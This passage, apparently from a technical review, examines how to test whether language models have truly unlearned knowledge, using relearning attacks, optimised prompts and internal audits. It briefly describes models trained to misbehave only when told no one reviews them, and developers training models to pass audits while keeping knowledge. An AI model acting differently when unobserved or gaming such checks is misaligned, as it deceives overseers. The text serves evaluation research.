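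The experiment showed almost nothing with typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes, because a network that has never seen those pictures still classifies nearly all of them correctly. The effect was also smaller on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from 85.7% to 93.4% in the SCRUB network and fell from 67.5% to 63.5% in the retrained network. The SCRUB network had started 18 points above the retrained one, so an ordinary test would already have shown that it had not forgotten all the pictures.

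Siddiqui and colleagues looked for what distinguished the methods that resisted. One measure was the distance between the weights before and after unlearning. Methods that had moved the weights only a little, such as SCRUB, were the most vulnerable. The other measure was *linear mode connectivity*. With w_P for the original weights and w_U for the unlearned ones, they tested networks along the straight line

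w(a) = (1 − a)·w_P + a·w_U, for a from 0 to 1

Accuracy collapsed partway along the line between the weights of the original network and those of a network retrained from scratch. It did not collapse between the original and the SCRUB network, which suggests that unlearning had made only a minor adjustment to the same solution. The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to relearning better than a collapse in accuracy did. One method produced a clear collapse but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further.

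They then designed methods to move the weights further. The simplest adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. An older method trains on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights. The table shows both methods' accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes before and after further training on the retain set.

| Unlearning method | Epochs of unlearning | Before | After |
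|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking weights | 10 | 94.50% | 99.28% |
| Shrinking weights | 100 | 41.75% | 66.14% |
| Adding noise | 1 | 43.50% | 61.07% |
| Adding noise | 100 | 45.75% | 58.59% |

Noise worked after a single epoch, but even after 100 epochs, further training raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures by 13 points. Some of that gain may be general improvement, since accuracy on the ordinary test pictures also rose, from 86.0% to 89.6%. The methods that best limited the recovery of accuracy on the forgotten pictures tended to have the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

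Distance is a useful warning sign, but it cannot show that information is gone. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights far from where they started without changing the network's outputs.

### Why unrelated training can help

The network originally learned the retain set and the forget set together, so the two are not really unrelated. *Unicycling helps your French* (Stone and Harvey, 1996) described an effect in which a network recovers old associations when it learns an unrelated task. Similarly, when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with test pictures that the network had never trained on, the forgotten pictures still came back, though somewhat less.

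The simple linear network behind free-lunch learning shows when this should happen. As before, forgetting changes the network's *n* weights from w₀ to w₀ + *v*, with *v* random. The network now learns a new task whose inputs span *m* directions, and *P* picks out the part of any change that lies along them. Let *e* be the smallest change that the undamaged network would have needed to learn this task. After training, the damaged network's weights are

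w₀ + v − Pv + e

Training has removed *Pv*, as in free-lunch learning, but has added *e*. For an old item with input *x*, the squared error changes on average by

(e·x)² − |v|²|Px|² / n

With the retain set, *e* is zero because the original weights already gave those answers, so the error can only fall on average. With an unrelated task, *e* could point in any of the *m* directions, and (e·x)² then averages |e|²|Px|²/m. The old answers improve on average if

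|e|² / m < |v|² / n

In other words, the new task helps only if the damage per direction is larger than the change the task requires per direction. Suppose forgetting moved 100 weights by a total distance of 10, so the right-hand side is 1. A new task with 20 directions then helps if the undamaged network could have learned it by moving less than √20, or about 4.5. A task that needs a bigger change does more harm than good. As with free-lunch learning, the formula explains how such recovery is possible but does not predict how much to expect in a real network.

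Language models can recover lost accuracy after very little training. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned WMDP's biology material with RMU. The model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 29.9% after. Training on just five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy to 62.4%, restoring 94% of what it had lost.

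RMU had probably disrupted the whole subject in much the same way, and a small change to the weights undid the disruption everywhere at once. Five retained examples are unlikely to have taught the answers to more than a thousand questions. A trick such as choosing the longest option would not be enough either, since that scores only 46%.

Even so, Feng and colleagues show why this experiment needs a model that never learned the material. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about those authors, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped it guess.

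Feng and colleagues also found that models tended to recover with fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data. An evaluator should therefore try both plain text and questions, and give the same examples to a comparison model. For WMDP's biology questions, the comparison model could be one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

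## How the tests give wrong verdicts

Phi-1.5 improved on questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, although it had no earlier knowledge of them to recover. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, an evaluator would probably have raised a false alarm by reporting that knowledge had survived. The opposite error is a false pass, in which a model relearns slowly or not at all even though its weights still hold the knowledge.

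### Recovery without memory

Feng and colleagues conclude that Phi-1.5's improvement came from accidental regularities in the benchmark. A retain-only model would benefit from them too, so the evaluator should give it the same training and subtract its gain from the unlearned model's.

Some scoring methods also give higher scores to a model that has recovered none of the forgotten knowledge. *BLUR* (2025) reports that retraining raised scores for every dataset and unlearning method it covers, even when the retraining text had little to do with the forgotten subject. Its score measures how much of the original model's answer reappears, in order, in the retrained model's answer. "The author was born in Lima" matches five of the six words in "The author was born in Paris", so a model that has only regained its ability to write sentences will score higher unless the score counts only the name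 or date.

Results can also depend on how the model's answers are scored. Feng and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions in two ways, taking the model's answer to be either the most probable letter or the option with the most probable full text. After retraining, unlearned models regained most of their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, especially if the unlearning method was NPO.

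Another experiment measured memorisation by finding the shortest string of tokens that would make a model give the right answer. A short string counted as a sign of memorisation. When the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, unlearning made little difference. When the right letter had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, the unlearning methods RMU and NPO both looked effective. When the model had to write out the answer, NPO appeared to have increased memorisation.

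If a model recovers only on multiple-choice questions, it may have learned a shortcut for choosing letters rather than regained the knowledge. But a model that fails to write out an answer may still retain the knowledge, as Hu and colleagues showed when they reset the layer that RMU had corrupted. Evaluators should therefore test several answer formats and compare the unlearned model with a retain-only model in each.

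### How much a prompt can carry

A prompt can supply information too. Łucki and colleagues, who restored most of an RMU model's biology score with five retained examples, also attacked an RMU model without training it. They used a program to search for 100 tokens that would bring out forgotten answers when placed before any question. The best string raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%.

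Feng and colleagues estimated whether the string could simply have contained the answers. Picking one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the test has just under 1,300 questions, so the correct answers amount to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token in the prompt can carry log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits:

100 × 15 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prompt was therefore just large enough. In principle it needed much less room, because guessing already gets a quarter of the answers right. The least information that can raise accuracy from 25% to 55% is

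2 + 0.55 log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 log₂ 0.15 ≈ 0.29 bits

per question, where 0.15 is the probability of each of the three wrong options. For the whole test, that comes to about 380 bits.

However, a prompt with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The program used fewer than ten questions in its search, so it had no direct access to the answers to the other questions. It more likely found a string that partly reversed the effect of RMU.

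Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the biology test until it had memorised the answers. They used this copy and seven of the questions to optimise a prompt, then gave the prompt to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge, but this prompt may only have helped the model use biology it already knew. One could check by optimising a prompt on a copy that had memorised wrong answers. If that prompt also raised the original model's accuracy, the gain would not be due to right answers in the prompt.

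The prompt raised the score by 14 points in a model that had never been through unlearning. An evaluator should therefore try any optimised prompt on a model that never learned the material. The score also depends on how answers are graded. In tests by Feng and colleagues, an optimised prompt brought an unlearned model to 53.9% when they graded its most probable answer letter, but only 26.3% when they graded the answers it wrote.

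They propose a principle of *minimal information injection*, under which a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They also want evaluators to set and publish an "injection budget". For a prompt, one can count tokens. For retraining, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs. It uses the model's loss in bits, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability:

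EDL = Σ (loss on each example just before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Suppose an evaluator retrains a model on 100 four-choice questions. The loss is 2 bits on each of the first 20, the same as guessing, and 0.5 bits on each of the rest. If the final loss on new questions is also 0.5 bits, the model has absorbed 20 × 1.5 = 30 bits. Suppose the loss on 1,000 held-out questions has also fallen from 2 bits to 0.5, a total gain of 1,500 bits. The 30 bits absorbed in retraining cannot have supplied separate answers to all those questions.

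Retraining could have taught the model a rule such as "choose the longest option", which takes few bits to learn and helps with every question. Counting bits therefore does not replace comparison with a model that was never taught the material. The measure also depends on the learning rate and optimiser, and learning the layout of an answer uses bits early in training. Donoway and colleagues suggest counting only the tokens that contain the answer itself.

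### When related knowledge does the work

A model may learn something quickly because its other knowledge makes it easy. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models on recorded chess games but left replies to check out of the loss, so the models read these moves without being trained to predict them. When the researchers later included the replies in the loss, the models reached the target score with at most 0.78% of the data that a new network needed. Including a short warm-up to restore the optimiser, the figure was at most 7.5%. Savings relative to the new network were therefore over 92%, even though the models had not previously been trained in this skill.

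Training on replies to check does not seem to have been essential. Other models were trained only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, they ranked the player's actual move above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models.

These results show a weakness in controls based on Nelson's shuffled pairs. Marosi and Antal also taught their models a false rule, which used a fixed scramble to replace each correct reply with another move. The true and false rules were about equally hard for new networks to learn. But models already trained on the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the false rule as the true one. In an unlearned model, such a difference would look like memory of the true rule.

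A language model can also learn true facts faster than false ones without having been taught either. Marosi and Antal trained a language model with 7 billion weights without teaching it to predict the names of capital cities. It later needed 12 times as much data to learn scrambled country-capital pairs as to learn the true ones. Learning true answers faster than false ones is therefore clear evidence of memory only for arbitrary facts, such as random birthdays. For other facts, the evaluator should also teach the true and false versions to a model that was never taught the facts, and compare the results.

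Relearning could still detect real memory when models were compared with never-taught models that started from the same score. Marosi and Antal found that the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as much data as models that had learned the skill and then lost it. They also trained both kinds of model on games, still leaving the replies out of the loss. Within 12 steps, models made to unlearn the skill by raising the loss scored between 0.81 and 0.91 out of 1, while the never-taught models' scores changed by less than 0.03.

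The comparison model should also be equally capable in general. In chess and web text, Marosi and Antal found that the data needed to reach a target score fell about tenfold for each log-odds unit by which a fully trained model at the same stage exceeded that score. A comparison model half a unit behind would need about three times as much data, and an evaluator could mistake the difference for savings.

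### When suppression hides savings

A false pass can occur because relearning first has to reverse whatever stopped the model from giving the answer. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an invented grammar with six ways of writing each symbol, then continued training them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three, but a simple classifier could still tell from the models' internal values which symbol each omitted form stood for.

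Luo and colleagues retrained the models on the full grammar at different stages of the restricted training. The longer the restricted training had lasted, the more steps a model needed to use the deleted forms normally again. This delay began to grow while the classifier was still almost perfectly accurate, so lost knowledge was not its only cause. The restricted training had kept making the deleted forms less probable, and relearning had to reverse that. For the simplest rules of the grammar, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, so savings were negative even while the knowledge was intact.

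These timings come from a single run, and a new network is not the best comparison because it has not learned to avoid the deleted forms. A network trained only on the other three would have learned to avoid them. In a similar experiment with English and French, relearning speed was a better guide to forgetting. Models that had recently stopped writing French recovered it immediately, but they relearned it much less well once their internal representations of French had deteriorated.

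Unlearning often suppresses answers far more than never learning them would, as it did in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The simple model of savings can include this suppression. If *s* is the extra strength needed to overcome it, relearning takes

T = (c − m + s) / v

where *c* is the strength needed to pass, *m* is what remains of the old memory and *v* is the strength gained per step. Suppose a retain-only model needs 40 steps, the remaining memory saves 16, and the suppression costs 26. The unlearned model then needs 50 steps, and its savings are −25%.

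A sham treatment can expose the hidden memory. The evaluator applies the same unlearning method to the retain-only model and then trains it on the forget set. If the suppression adds 26 steps for this model too, it needs 66 steps. The unlearned model needs only 50, so memory saved it 16. Some methods would suppress the retain-only model less, and the comparison would then underestimate the savings. NPO, for example, pushes less hard against answers that are already unlikely.

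Testing held-out forgotten items, as Deeb and Roger did, can also get past suppression that the facts share.

### When the whole model learns slowly

Unlearning can also make a network worse at learning anything. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) used eight unlearning methods to remove a fifth of an image classifier's training pictures. They then froze each network except for a new final layer, which they trained to recognise 102 kinds of flower. Networks retrained without the deleted pictures reached 90.3% accuracy. The unlearned networks ranged from 89.7% down to 75.5%, and the lowest score came from the method that trains on random labels.

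The flowers were a new task, so the shortfall reflects a change in the networks' general abilities. This experiment measured accuracy rather than speed, but an evaluator can also use new material to check for such a change in a relearning test. Suppose an unlearned model and a retain-only model both need 40 steps to learn the forget set, which suggests no savings. If the unlearned model needs 60 steps to learn comparable new facts and the retain-only model needs 40, the unlearned model has learned the forgotten facts in two thirds of the expected time.

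Some of the new facts should come from subjects close to the forgotten one, because a test that uses only facts about football might miss damage that slows all learning about viruses. *PreUnlearn* (2026) measures how unlearning changes perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly. After unlearning by raising the loss, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was 5.2 times as high on the text closest to the forget set and 2.4 times as high on the most distant. With NPO, perplexity on the closest text rose at most 1.65-fold across the models tested.

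Networks can also learn more slowly after very long training, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed with small image-recognition tasks that this tends to happen after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge found the same pattern in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026).

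Researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. The smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle. A model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh cycle and then got worse. Their fitted formula predicts that the decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with 1 billion weights and after 9 trillion in one with 7 billion.

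An unlearning run of a few hundred steps uses far less text than that, so loss of plasticity is unlikely to explain slow relearning after a single run. It is more plausible when the unlearned model has had much more training overall than the comparison model. In either case, measuring how fast the model learns new facts would reveal it.

### When the settings are wrong

When an unlearning method makes a model hard to fine-tune, the remedy is to try more fine-tuning settings. Deeb and Roger overcame RepNoise this way, and they cite a similar method, Tampering Attack Resistance, that fails when only a small set of weights is fine-tuned. If the model recovers the knowledge at some settings but not others, the method may only resist certain kinds of training.

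The share of weights that the evaluator retrains can affect the result even without such defences. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made five models misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. One stopped warning users about clear dangers. They compared each model with a control that lacked the hidden behaviour, and could not distinguish the two using any of ten kinds of prompt attack.

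Kane and colleagues then trained both models in each pair on open examples of the behaviour, updating only 5% of the weights. All five models with a hidden behaviour learned it more strongly than their controls. The difference disappeared when the researchers updated too many weights, because the controls learned the behaviour as well, and neither model learned anything when they updated too few. The best range was usually 3% to 10%, but for one behaviour it was 10% to 50%. These experiments tested hidden behaviours rather than unlearned facts, but a relearning test could also miss savings if it updated too many or too few weights.

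A high learning rate may also destroy the memory the test is meant to find. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, tripling the learning rate changed the models' output three times as fast but degraded their internal representations nine times as fast. If forgotten facts held out of the retraining behave similarly, a high learning rate could erase them before they become accessible.

Yoon and colleagues re-examined BLUR's results by testing after every step and reporting the highest score, so as to catch temporary recovery. But choosing the highest of many scores can create a false alarm. Deeb and Roger tested six learning rates after each of six epochs, which gives 36 scores. With 314 test questions over two runs, chance moves a guessing model's score by about 2.4 points, so the best of 36 could easily be 5 points above the 25% expected from guessing. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing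 the settings on one set of held-out questions and reporting the score on another.

The table lists the main errors with the symptom to look for and the control that exposes each one.

| Error | Cause | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Retraining or a prompt supplies answers or test-taking tricks | A never-taught model improves too | Give a retain-only model the same training or prompt |
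| False alarm | Related knowledge makes the material easy | A never-taught model also learns true answers faster than false ones | Teach both versions to an equally capable retain-only model |
| False alarm | The score rewards fluency or a way of choosing letters | Recovery appears in only one format | Use several formats and score only the fact |
| False alarm | The evaluator reports the best of many scores | A small gain disappears on other questions | Choose settings on separate questions |
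| False pass | Relearning must first undo suppression | Forgotten facts take longer to learn than new ones | Apply the same unlearning to a retain-only model, or test held-out facts |
| False pass | Damage or loss of plasticity slows all learning | New facts also take longer to learn | Compare learning speed on new facts from near and distant subjects |
| False pass | The method resists fine-tuning | Recovery depends heavily on the settings | Vary the learning rate, optimiser and share of weights trained |
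| False pass | The learning rate or budget is unsuitable | The test finds nothing even in a model known to hide the facts | Adjust the settings on that model first |

### When developers train for the test

Developers have good reason to use relearning tests while designing their methods. *RepSelect* (2026) compares methods for removing a model's tendency to produce text about animal abuse. Several seemed to work, but one epoch of relearning reversed almost all of their effect. The RepSelect method normally includes an adversary in its unlearning procedure, and Tran and Woo designed their method to make relearning take longer.

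Optimising for a test makes a good result less informative. Deeb and Roger state the developer's aim as finding the unlearning method *U* that achieves

min over U of [max over attacks of (average accuracy on held-out facts after the attack)]

The maximum covers every attack that has access to the weights and the other forgotten facts. A developer who trains a model against one attack at fixed settings lowers accuracy after that attack, but other attacks may still work. If one of them recovers facts that nobody could guess, that is as strong evidence of hidden knowledge as it was before. A pass, however, becomes weaker evidence of removal. Suppose a test with no false alarms used to detect hidden knowledge in nine out of ten models that contain it, but detects it in only three out of ten when developers have trained them to pass. A pass then multiplies the odds of removal by only about 1.4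 (1/0.7), instead of ten.

Asking developers to match a retain-only model's relearning time, instead of making relearning as slow as possible, at least gives them no reason to damage the model. But a developer could match the time without removing anything. In the earlier example, if suppression added 16 steps and memory saved 16, the unlearned model would need 40 steps, the same as the retain-only one. Retraining on some facts and testing others might reveal the memory, unless the developer had trained against that test as well.

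A relearning score can remain useful if the evaluator chooses the facts, formats and training settings after the developer has finished, and adapts the attack to the unlearning method. The evaluator should also check whether the test still detects hidden knowledge in models trained to pass it. One way is to build a decoy like Deeb and Roger's, with the facts stored in frozen layers, and train the other layers to pass the relearning test. If the decoy passes, the developer's model could also have passed with its knowledge intact.

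## Checking the verdict against the inside of the model

An evaluator who can retrain a model can also examine the values it computes while answering. If those values still indicate a supposedly forgotten name that the model never produces, relearning should be quick. Relearning can be slow for reasons unrelated to memory, so either test's verdict is more believable when the two agree. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a large collection of unlearned models in *Measure, Don't Optimize*.

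### Reading intermediate states as words

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, and the model turns only the last layer's list into a prediction. A *lens* turns an earlier layer's list into words as well. The simplest one, the *logit lens*, applies the model's output step directly to the earlier list. The logit lens can fail on an unlearned model, because unlearning may change how the middle layers encode a word without removing the word.

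Song and colleagues call their audit J-Access. It uses the *Jacobian lens*, which first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the list. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. With *h* for the intermediate list, *J* for the Jacobian averaged over ordinary text, and *W* for the model's output weights, the score of every token in the vocabulary is

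z = W · norm(J·h)

where *norm* is the rescaling that the model always applies before its output step. The audit then works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question that concerns a forgotten author without naming the author.
2. Drop the question if the model produces any part of the name, because an ordinary test would catch that.
3. Apply the lens to the values in a band of middle and later layers.
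4. Count the name as accessible if any piece of it is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the places checked.

Pieces of a name sometimes reach the top ten in a model that never learned about the author. Song and colleagues therefore put the same questions to the original model and a retain-only model. With *A* for the share of questions on which the name is accessible,

J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_retain-only) / (A_original − A_retain-only)

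J-Access is 0 when the unlearned model's share equals the retain-only model's, and 1 when it equals the original's. If the shares were 45% for the unlearned model, 10% for the retain-only model and 60% for the original, J-Access would be (45 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.7.

### What 398 models had kept

Song and colleagues audited 398 publicly released models produced by eight methods for making a model forget some of TOFU's invented authors. In 85% of them, those authors' names were more accessible than in the retain-only model. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had moved less than a third of the way from the original level to the retain-only level. The table shows six of the methods.

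| Method | Models above the retain-only level | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | 100% | 1.00 |
| RMU | 83% | 0.88 |
| GradDiff | 85% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 0.62 |
| IdkDPO | 87% | 0.59 |
| NPO | 46% | 0.00 |

IdkNLL and IdkDPO both train a model to say it does not know. IdkNLL uses plain fine-tuning on "I don't know", and it typically left the names as accessible as they were before unlearning. IdkDPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer, which also makes that answer less likely, and the median accessibility of the names was much lower. Since a high refusal rate is compatible with both results, it can't be used to determine how accessible the names still are.

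NPO's median of zero is harder to interpret because NPO pushes the old answers down, so even a name that unlearning has merely suppressed could drop out of the top ten.

The readings seem to reflect what the models had learned. The audit found no such signal for comparable invented authors the models had never seen, and refitting the lens after unlearning made little difference.

### Predicting recovery

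Song and colleagues then retrained selected models, along with the retain-only model, on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on questions about the rest. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the right answer rose from below half of the original model's score to at least half. *Excess revival* is the share of revived answers minus the retain-only model's share. They also counted the steps until the average probability of the held-out answers reached half of the original model's level.

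The table gives rank correlations with J-Access before retraining. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

| Comparison | Correlation with J-Access |
|---|---|
| Steps to recover | −0.70 |
| Excess revival | +0.35 |
| Excess revival, adjusted for test results before retraining | +0.33 |
| Excess revival, among models unlearned with the same method | +0.45 |
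| The same, looking for words of the answer as well as the name | +0.71 |
| Excess revival, among models that passed the behavioural test | +0.18 |

Models with higher scores recovered faster and further, and this was not only because some methods are weaker than others. But the −0.70 figure probably overstates what the audit adds, because it doesn't adjust for where each model started. A model that already assigns a fairly high probability to the right answers has less to recover.

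The correlation of +0.18 among the models that passed matters most in practice, because a developer would not normally release a model that failed the behavioural test. If the two measures have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.18 means that the model with the higher J-Access recovers more in about 56% of pairs, compared with about 75% for a correlation of 0.70. The models that passed may resemble one another more, which would lower the correlation.

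### Models but not facts

J-Access barely predicted which facts would return. Song and colleagues compared pairs of forgotten facts in the same model, one that came back and one that did not. The version of J-Access they chose in advance ranked the returning fact higher 50.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. Another version reached 55.5%. The model's probability for the answer before retraining did slightly better, at 58.2%, and adding J-Access to the other predictors made no practical difference.

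To explain this, Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share. They draw on *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), which describes experiments on two models with about 7 billion weights that had unlearned well-known concepts. The experimenters restored the original values or weights in parts of each model to see which parts would bring back the lost knowledge. The results suggested that unlearning had left the stored facts intact but changed how the later layers used them.

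If so, J-Access measures how thoroughly unlearning has blocked the route. Retraining on a few facts reopens it for the others too, and which ones come back depends mostly on what happens during retraining. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that retraining mainly reverses changes along directions that many facts share.

### Swapping values between models

A lens only reads the intermediate values, so it can miss information in an unfamiliar form. *Activation patching* tests whether a model can use those values. The experimenter runs a text through one model, replaces some of its intermediate values with those another model computed for the same text, and lets the first model finish its computation. Patching doesn't change the weights, unlike the method of Plantinga and colleagues, who exchanged whole layers between speech models.

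Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned this into the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). They first patch a retain-only model's values into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the original model predicts the answer. This makes the answer less likely, because the retain-only model's values lack the forgotten fact. The drop in log-probability, *d*, shows how much the fact depends on that layer. The score leaves out the earliest layers, where the drop is negligible because the original model's later layers can still supply the answer.

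Next, they patch in the unlearned model's values and measure the drop again, as *u*. If unlearning removed the fact, *u* should be as large as *d*. If the fact is still there, the original model can use it and *u* should be near zero. The score for one fact is

UDS = Σ d × (u/d) / Σ d

summed over the layers that matter, with each ratio u/d limited to the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retain-only model.

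In one example, the fact to be forgotten was an author's genre, historical fiction, and the model was unlearned with IdkDPO. At one of the later layers, *d* was 1.299 and *u* was 0.299. The retain-only model's values made each token of the answer about 3.7 times less likely, while the unlearned model's values made it only 1.3 times less likely. Across all layers, the UDS was 0.209. A comparable score based on the logit lens was 0.801, which would have suggested that most of the fact was gone. Unlearning had apparently changed how the middle layers encoded the answer, but the original model's later layers could still decode it.

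Lee, Kim and Jo checked the score on 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that had not. In 97.1% of comparisons between the two groups, the model that had not trained on the set scored higher, and a threshold of 0.77 separated the groups best. A small model trained on only half of the forget set scored 0.496. None of these models had been through unlearning, so the threshold may not suit a model in which unlearning has hidden the facts.

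They then scored 150 unlearned models. Those trained with IdkNLL scored between 0.039 and 0.253, in line with their high J-Access. In one of them, yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, while every other type averaged below 0.05. Averages over a forget set can therefore hide large differences between kinds of fact. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated to a name or a book title.

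The score is capped at 1, so a badly damaged model can get the same score as a perfectly unlearned one. Lee, Kim and Jo tested it only on TOFU. Computing it also requires a retain-only model, although ranking the 150 models by *u* alone gave almost the same order.

### Training against the audit

Song and colleagues found that J-Access and UDS mostly agree, with a correlation of −0.72. The correlation is negative because surviving knowledge is indicated by a high J-Access but a low UDS. They then tested whether a developer could improve unlearning by training a model to lower its J-Access. They added a penalty for accessible names to the unlearning objective and ran the training three times at each of two penalty strengths. The table compares the average results with those of models unlearned in other ways, including some they selected for a high or low UDS.

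| Unlearned model | J-Access | UDS | Forgotten answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, high UDS | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, high UDS | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 2.0% |
| GradDiff, low UDS | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, low UDS | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |

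The penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but more of the forgotten answers came back after retraining. UDS hardly changed. Song and colleagues conclude that the training made the names harder to read with the lens without removing the underlying knowledge. With only three runs per setting, it is less certain that the penalty increased recovery than that it failed to reduce it. The penalty also lowered the models' general ability from 0.53 to 0.47.

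UDS was not reliable either. With the moderate penalty, the models averaged a UDS of 0.78, just above the threshold Lee, Kim and Jo propose for calling a model erased, but more than a third of the forgotten answers returned.

The two scores together seem to indicate recovery better than either does alone. The model without a penalty and the GradDiff model with low UDS have similar J-Access, yet 28.3% of the answers revived in one and 80.0% in the other. UDS distinguishes these two models. The model without a penalty and the IdkDPO model have similar UDS but very different recovery, and J-Access distinguishes them. The three models with good results on both scores recovered 2.5% of the answers or less. This pattern comes from eight rows, several of them chosen as extremes, so it needs testing on models that weren't chosen that way.

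The IdkDPO row also shows that training a model to say it does not know can produce forgetting that withstands this retraining. But Lee, Kim and Jo's example of historical fiction came from another IdkDPO model, where the fact was largely intact, so knowing which method a developer used does not replace testing the model.

### Resistance or collapse

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has wrecked it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for this by measuring how sensitive a model's predictions are to each of its weights. For each weight, they take the slope of the loss on a text, square it, and average over many texts. With *F* for the resulting list before unlearning and *F′* for the list afterwards, the change is

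change = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%

where the bars stand for the overall size of a list. They compute it separately for text on the forgotten subject, text on neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia.

Eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each unlearned on WMDP by a different method, fell into three groups after retraining on 50 documents from the forget set.

| Models | Change on the forgotten subject | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
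|---|---|---|---|
| Three that unlearning barely altered | 0.03% to 0.08% | 0.2% to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Five altered mainly around the subject, including RMU and NPO | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Three altered throughout, including GradDiff | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

Across all 11, the change on the forgotten subject had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained (p = 0.030). Ataee and Triantafillou take this as a sign that the measure gives information about relearning that an accuracy test does not, though they add that a large change does not prove that the removal will last.

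Their own accuracy figures suggest a simpler explanation for most of the correlation, which is that models that lost more accuracy had more to regain. The three barely altered models had lost almost no accuracy, so they had almost none to regain. The five in the middle group regained between 95% and 110% of what they had lost. For these eight models, the drop in accuracy after unlearning would have predicted the recovery almost perfectly. Within the middle group, the model with the largest internal change regained the least because it had lost the least.

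The change on general text is more useful, since it shows which models stayed at chance only because they had collapsed. A general knowledge test shows this too. Unlearning by raising the loss cut Llama's accuracy on general questions from 65.7% to 26.8%, and relearning raised it to only 28.7%.

Collapse does not show that the knowledge is gone. The same method left another model, Zephyr-7B, guessing on everything. Retraining then raised its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5% and its accuracy on the forgotten subjects by 16.5 points, more than half of the drop caused by unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou say this repaired a collapsed model rather than recovered the targeted knowledge. But the 50 retraining documents are unlikely to have taught the model that many answers, so the repair probably made surviving knowledge accessible again. An evaluator who finds a collapsed model should record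 no verdict on whether the knowledge was removed, however well the model resists relearning.

### Information about the forget set

Goel and colleagues estimate what a model's internal values reveal about which texts were in the forget set. They train two simple classifiers to pick out those texts, one from the original model's last layer and one from the unlearned model's, and require the two to make the same predictions. The information that both can still use is the *residual knowledge*, and the information that only the original model provides is the *unlearned knowledge*.

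Whether a text belonged to the forget set is a yes-or-no question, so residual knowledge of the answer is at most one bit. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, residual knowledge on TOFU was 0.41 bits after unlearning by raising the loss, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a model retrained without the forget set. Across three families of models, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks. The correlation was only 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

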